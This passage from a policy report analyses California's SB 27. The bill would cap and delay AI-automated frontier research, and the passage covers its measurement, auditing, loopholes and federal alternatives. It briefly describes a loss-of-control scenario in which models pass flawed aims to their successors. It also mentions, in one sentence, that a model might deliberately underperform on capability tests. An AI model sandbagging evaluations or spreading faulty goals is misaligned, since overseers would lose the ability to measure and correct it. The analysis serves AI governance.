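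The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which only the supply of compute limits progress. Rare faults in the models' aims could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". A model that does most of the research would help shape its successor, so it could pass on its faults. The loss of control could be irreversible, because the people trying to correct the models would depend on those same models to find out what was wrong.

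A milder speed-up could also cause problems. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that lawmaking becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts, and that much could go wrong between two quarterly reports.

### Measuring how close it is

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work and may have overstated Claude's share. The low February figure is some evidence against this, because a rater that wrongly attributed even 2% of human-led work to Claude would have put February at about 2% or more. This holds only if the raters applied the same standard in both months.

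The share rose at least 26-fold in six months. By the lag formula, a regulator who needed six months to respond and wanted to stop the rise at 50% would have had to act at about 2%, a trigger that would have looked absurdly cautious in February. Growth at that rate can't continue, since a share can't exceed 100%.

Other measures cover different parts of research:

| Measure | Result | What it captures | What it misses |
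|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Who directs the work | Whether people still understand it |
| Share of code written by AI | Over 90% at Anthropic | How much routine work AI does | Who decides what to build |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Research judgement | Everything after the choice |
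| Length of task that AI can reliably complete alone | Doubles about every four months | Ability to work without help | Whether companies use that ability for research |
| Overall speed of research | Less than doubled in August 2026, by Anthropic's estimate | The speed-up itself | How fast research would have gone without AI |

The figures for judgement and task length come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR had earlier found that task length doubled every seven months.

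The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If researchers spent 40% of their time writing code and AI did all of it instantly, the other 60% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This fits Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's production code, but that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. By November, the company was telling investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress.

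Companies can also ask their staff how much AI speeds them up, and SB 27 would make them publish the answers. People are not always good judges of this. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. (The tools have improved enormously since, but people's ability to judge their own speed may not have.)

None of these measures directly tests whether people can still follow and correct the research. Mehta's Capability Surge Index wouldn't either, since it tracks how fast models improve, not who improves them. A company could test this oversight by planting faults in AI-led work and recording how many its staff find and how quickly.

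### What SB 27 would require

The fullest account of the bill is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, and they advised one of the bill's sponsors, but they criticise much of the bill.

| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations |
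| Research cap, from 1 April 2027 | Limits frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents, to a percentage of the developer's compute; the percentage is still blank |
| Research delay, from 1 April 2027 | Bars a developer from using a new model for frontier research for a period after the last change to its weights; the length is still blank |
| State powers, from July 2027 | Let the Office of Emergency Services limit progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety |
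| Public reports | Cover the models' abilities, staff surveys and the use of compute |
| Independent checks of the reports | Become compulsory on 1 October 2028 |
| Penalties | Court orders, and fines for each violation and each day of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher; this percentage is blank too |

Only the attorney general could enforce the penalties, and none are criminal. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, even 0.01% would be $5 million a day, so the percentage left blank matters more than the fixed sum.

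Becker expects the bill to cover five companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Reports would be monthly, and the emergency office would review the cap and the delay every quarter. The office already receives reports of AI incidents under SB 53, but the bill would also give it the power to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says this power could extend to speed limits and even absolute limits on what models can do. Before using it, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Those steps would protect companies from arbitrary orders but add to the lag before the office can act.

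Like the positive neutral buffer in banking, the cap and the delay would apply from the start, so they wouldn't depend on officials recognising the danger in time. But the start date is doubtful. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027. A California law normally takes effect the January after it is passed, unless two thirds of both houses pass it as an urgent measure.

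California's politics are more favourable to AI regulation than they were two years ago, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill. He and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have now expressed support for new rules (Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026)). Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away.

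### What a percentage cap permits

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a developer that spends 64% of its compute on research into more capable AI, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. The rest runs safeguards or stands idle. If this developer has 100 units of compute, a cap of 15% cuts its capabilities research from 64 units to 15. But the cap is a share, so the permitted amount grows with the company:

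| Cap | Research allowed with 100 units | With 200 units | With 400 units | Doublings until research is back at 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 30 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 80 | 1.7 |
| 32% | 32 | 64 | 128 | 1.0 |

If a company's compute doubles every year, capping research at 15% of that compute keeps research below its previous level for about 25 months. Better methods would shorten that period. If the company started with 100 units of compute, the cap would allow 30 units for research after a year. If that year's progress also halved the compute needed for a given result, those 30 units would achieve as much as 60 did before.

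To hold research at 15 units, the emergency office would have to halve the cap each time total compute doubled. If compute doubled yearly and the office reviewed the cap quarterly, the cap would fall from 15% to 12.6%, 10.6%, 8.9% and 7.5%. Each cut would probably meet resistance, even though it would only keep research at the same level. A limit on the number of operations would not need these adjustments, but the office would have to set a separate limit for each company, or it would barely constrain the smaller ones.

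A percentage cap also gives companies a reason to grow. A developer that rents 100 more units of compute can use 15 of them for research if it uses the other 85 for something else. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a paced developer, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. AI would probably become cheaper and spread faster, so a rule meant to limit the danger from fast AI research could speed up job losses.

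Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes some of the bill's provisions but worries about fractional compute caps. One possible problem is that equal percentages preserve existing leads. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 1,000 units of compute could use 150 for research, while a rival with 200 could use only 30, so the rival couldn't catch up by concentrating on research. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill a gift to the leading companies, but replies that it disadvantages them because only they face restrictions.

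### What the delay adds

During the waiting period, a developer could train and test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to improve its designs or training methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the August proposal that set out the idea, suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, researchers would then be using models that can complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest models can (2^(−9/4) = 0.21).

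*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a delay has longer-term benefits, and that the best policy would combine them. While people still lead most research, they lose only part of their speed by working with an older model. Once AI does nearly all of the research, the delay limits how fast each generation can help build the next. The eleven-day generation in the earlier example would be impossible if every model had to wait nine months before working on a successor.

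The waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, which could discourage developers from fixing safety faults. If a developer found a fault in the eighth month of a nine-month wait, retraining the model to remove it would start the nine months again, so the developer would have a reason to leave the weights unchanged and work around the problem. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small safety corrections, but they would have to define which corrections count as small.

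### Federal action

Leicht distinguishes three ways to slow AI down. Input limits reduce the resources for research, safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard, and speed limits restrict how much progress a company may make in a given time. SB 27 starts with input limits and would let the state add speed limits later.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft federal SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. It combines civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would let states adopt stronger rules, so the Act need not displace SB 27 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release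 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

A speed limit on capabilities aims more directly at what people fear, but it is harder to enforce in time. Suppose the government allows a model's score on a standard index to rise by at most five points a quarter. A developer can measure the score only after training some version of the model. If the score has risen by 12 points, the government can forbid the developer to use the model, but the model already exists and someone could steal it. A model might also deliberately do badly on the test. The August proposal therefore limits inputs first and adjusts those limits based on measured capabilities, which requires the government to learn how much a given cut in compute slows progress.

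The federal government has already acted much faster than either bill would, without a published indicator. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, with very little lag between decision and effect. The models returned on 1 July. Because the order was unpublished, other developers could not tell which test results would bring them the same treatment. Outsiders also had no before-and-after measurements, so they couldn't judge whether the models were safer in July than in June.

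Secrecy can be justified, since an order that described a dangerous ability in detail might help attackers. The government could still have published the kind of evidence it relied on and the conditions for lifting the order. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A company can comply with such a private request, but its competitors can't learn from it where the limit lies.

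Leicht expects politicians to use blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models, if nobody has prepared better ones by the time progress alarms them. The June order gives this view some support, though it concerned access to finished models, not the pace of research.

### Counting inputs, and disguising them

The main advantage of limiting inputs to AI research is that officials can count them before anyone has been hurt. Research on frontier AI needs large numbers of chips, and a company can log what each one does. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies record the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job, classify each job as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

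Enforcing a delay in AI research depends on records of how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that an auditor who can't account for all of a company's compute can't rule out that some of it is running a forbidden model. He also warns against delaying only large training runs. Researchers would continue to find better methods, and the unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

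Companies can disguise capabilities research as other work without moving any chips. Dean and Larsen admit that nobody can draw a clear line between the two. For example, a project to make models follow instructions more reliably might count as safety, but it also makes the models more useful. They propose counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside that category so that others can judge the labels. They think managers under a cap can also mislabel work without meaning to deceive anyone, because they give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

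Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, a developer that reports using 15% for research, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%. If it is 6% of research compute, the true figure would be at most about 16%.

SB 27 has weaker checks than that. Independent verification would start 18 months after the cap, and the emergency office could not audit companies in the meantime. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold before anyone had to check the reports. AB 1, a companion bill, would place outside evaluators inside the companies. If both bills passed, those evaluators might close part of the gap.

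The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, which Lifland and colleagues consider easy to game. Imagine a company with 50 chips of type A and 50 of type B. On paper, an A chip performs twice as many operations, but for research the two are equally useful. If the company does its research on 30 B chips, it uses 30% of its real research capacity but reports

30 × 1 / (50 × 2 + 50 × 1) = 20%.

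A standard conversion table for chips would solve most of this problem, much as standard formulas limit what banks can do with their own risk models.

### Research that moves elsewhere

Lifland and colleagues worry most about one loophole, the exemption for small models. The cap and the delay apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training methods improve so fast that a new model just under that threshold could probably outperform the older, larger models that the delay would still allow. Companies could then use the small model to do their research, and the delay would barely slow them down. Lifland and colleagues' preferred remedy is to remove or revise the exemption.

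Research could also move to other companies. A startup below the spending threshold could rent a large developer's newest model and immediately use it for AI research, which would not count towards the developer's cap. The large developer might later acquire the results. A rule could forbid such arrangements, but regulators would struggle to distinguish them from ordinary business, because startups have always published, sold and licensed their ideas.

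The most common objection to such limits is that research will move to China, or that Chinese companies will catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage rests less on a few months' lead in research than on having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research and other work, compute increasingly substitutes for people, so the country with more chips can do more of that work. Lifland and colleagues added in August that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models and might steal American methods.

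The second reply is stronger for a company that copies than for one that innovates. Parrack's argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China. Parrack considers what would happen if those controls failed, or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. California faces a simpler version of the problem because it can limit only the companies within its jurisdiction. If the cap led a developer to do its research in another state, the federal government would have to decide whether to follow California or help the developer leave.

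### What the extra time would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of their plan, and think a year would probably be too short to prevent disaster unless governments used it to agree on something more durable. Lifland and colleagues call a one-year delay from SB 27 "quite optimistic". One of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the bill's limits would begin, and the others expect it later in 2027. If they are right, the bill may come too late, but if AI develops much more slowly than they expect, the limits will have delayed useful products for less benefit.

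A cap could slow safety research too, because many safety experiments also improve capabilities and would have to compete for the same 15%. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share for other research does rise from 4% to 11% after the cut, but a cap alone would not require that increase. The developer could give all the spare compute to customers, so the emergency office might have to use its power to set a minimum for safety.

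*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers does not slow capabilities progress. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risk at each level of capability and delays the benefits. In the model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, most of it early, cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

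In that model, the safety minimum provides almost all the benefit, and a cap on research adds little. The result holds for a particular limit on how much customers may lose, and it assumes that extra compute reliably produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. Still, it is a reason to take the safety minimum at least as seriously as the cap, especially since a cap alone would tend to move compute towards customers.

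Nobody has strong evidence for any particular percentage. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that at least 70% of compute should serve customers and 25% should go to openly published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. By November, members of the same group were using caps of 10%, 15% and 20% as examples. They can reasonably answer that the emergency office would adjust the percentages every quarter as it learned how progress responded, but SB 27's effect depends heavily on the initial percentage. If the legislature filled in the blank with 60%, the developer in Larsen and Dean's example would have to give up only four of its 64 units of research.
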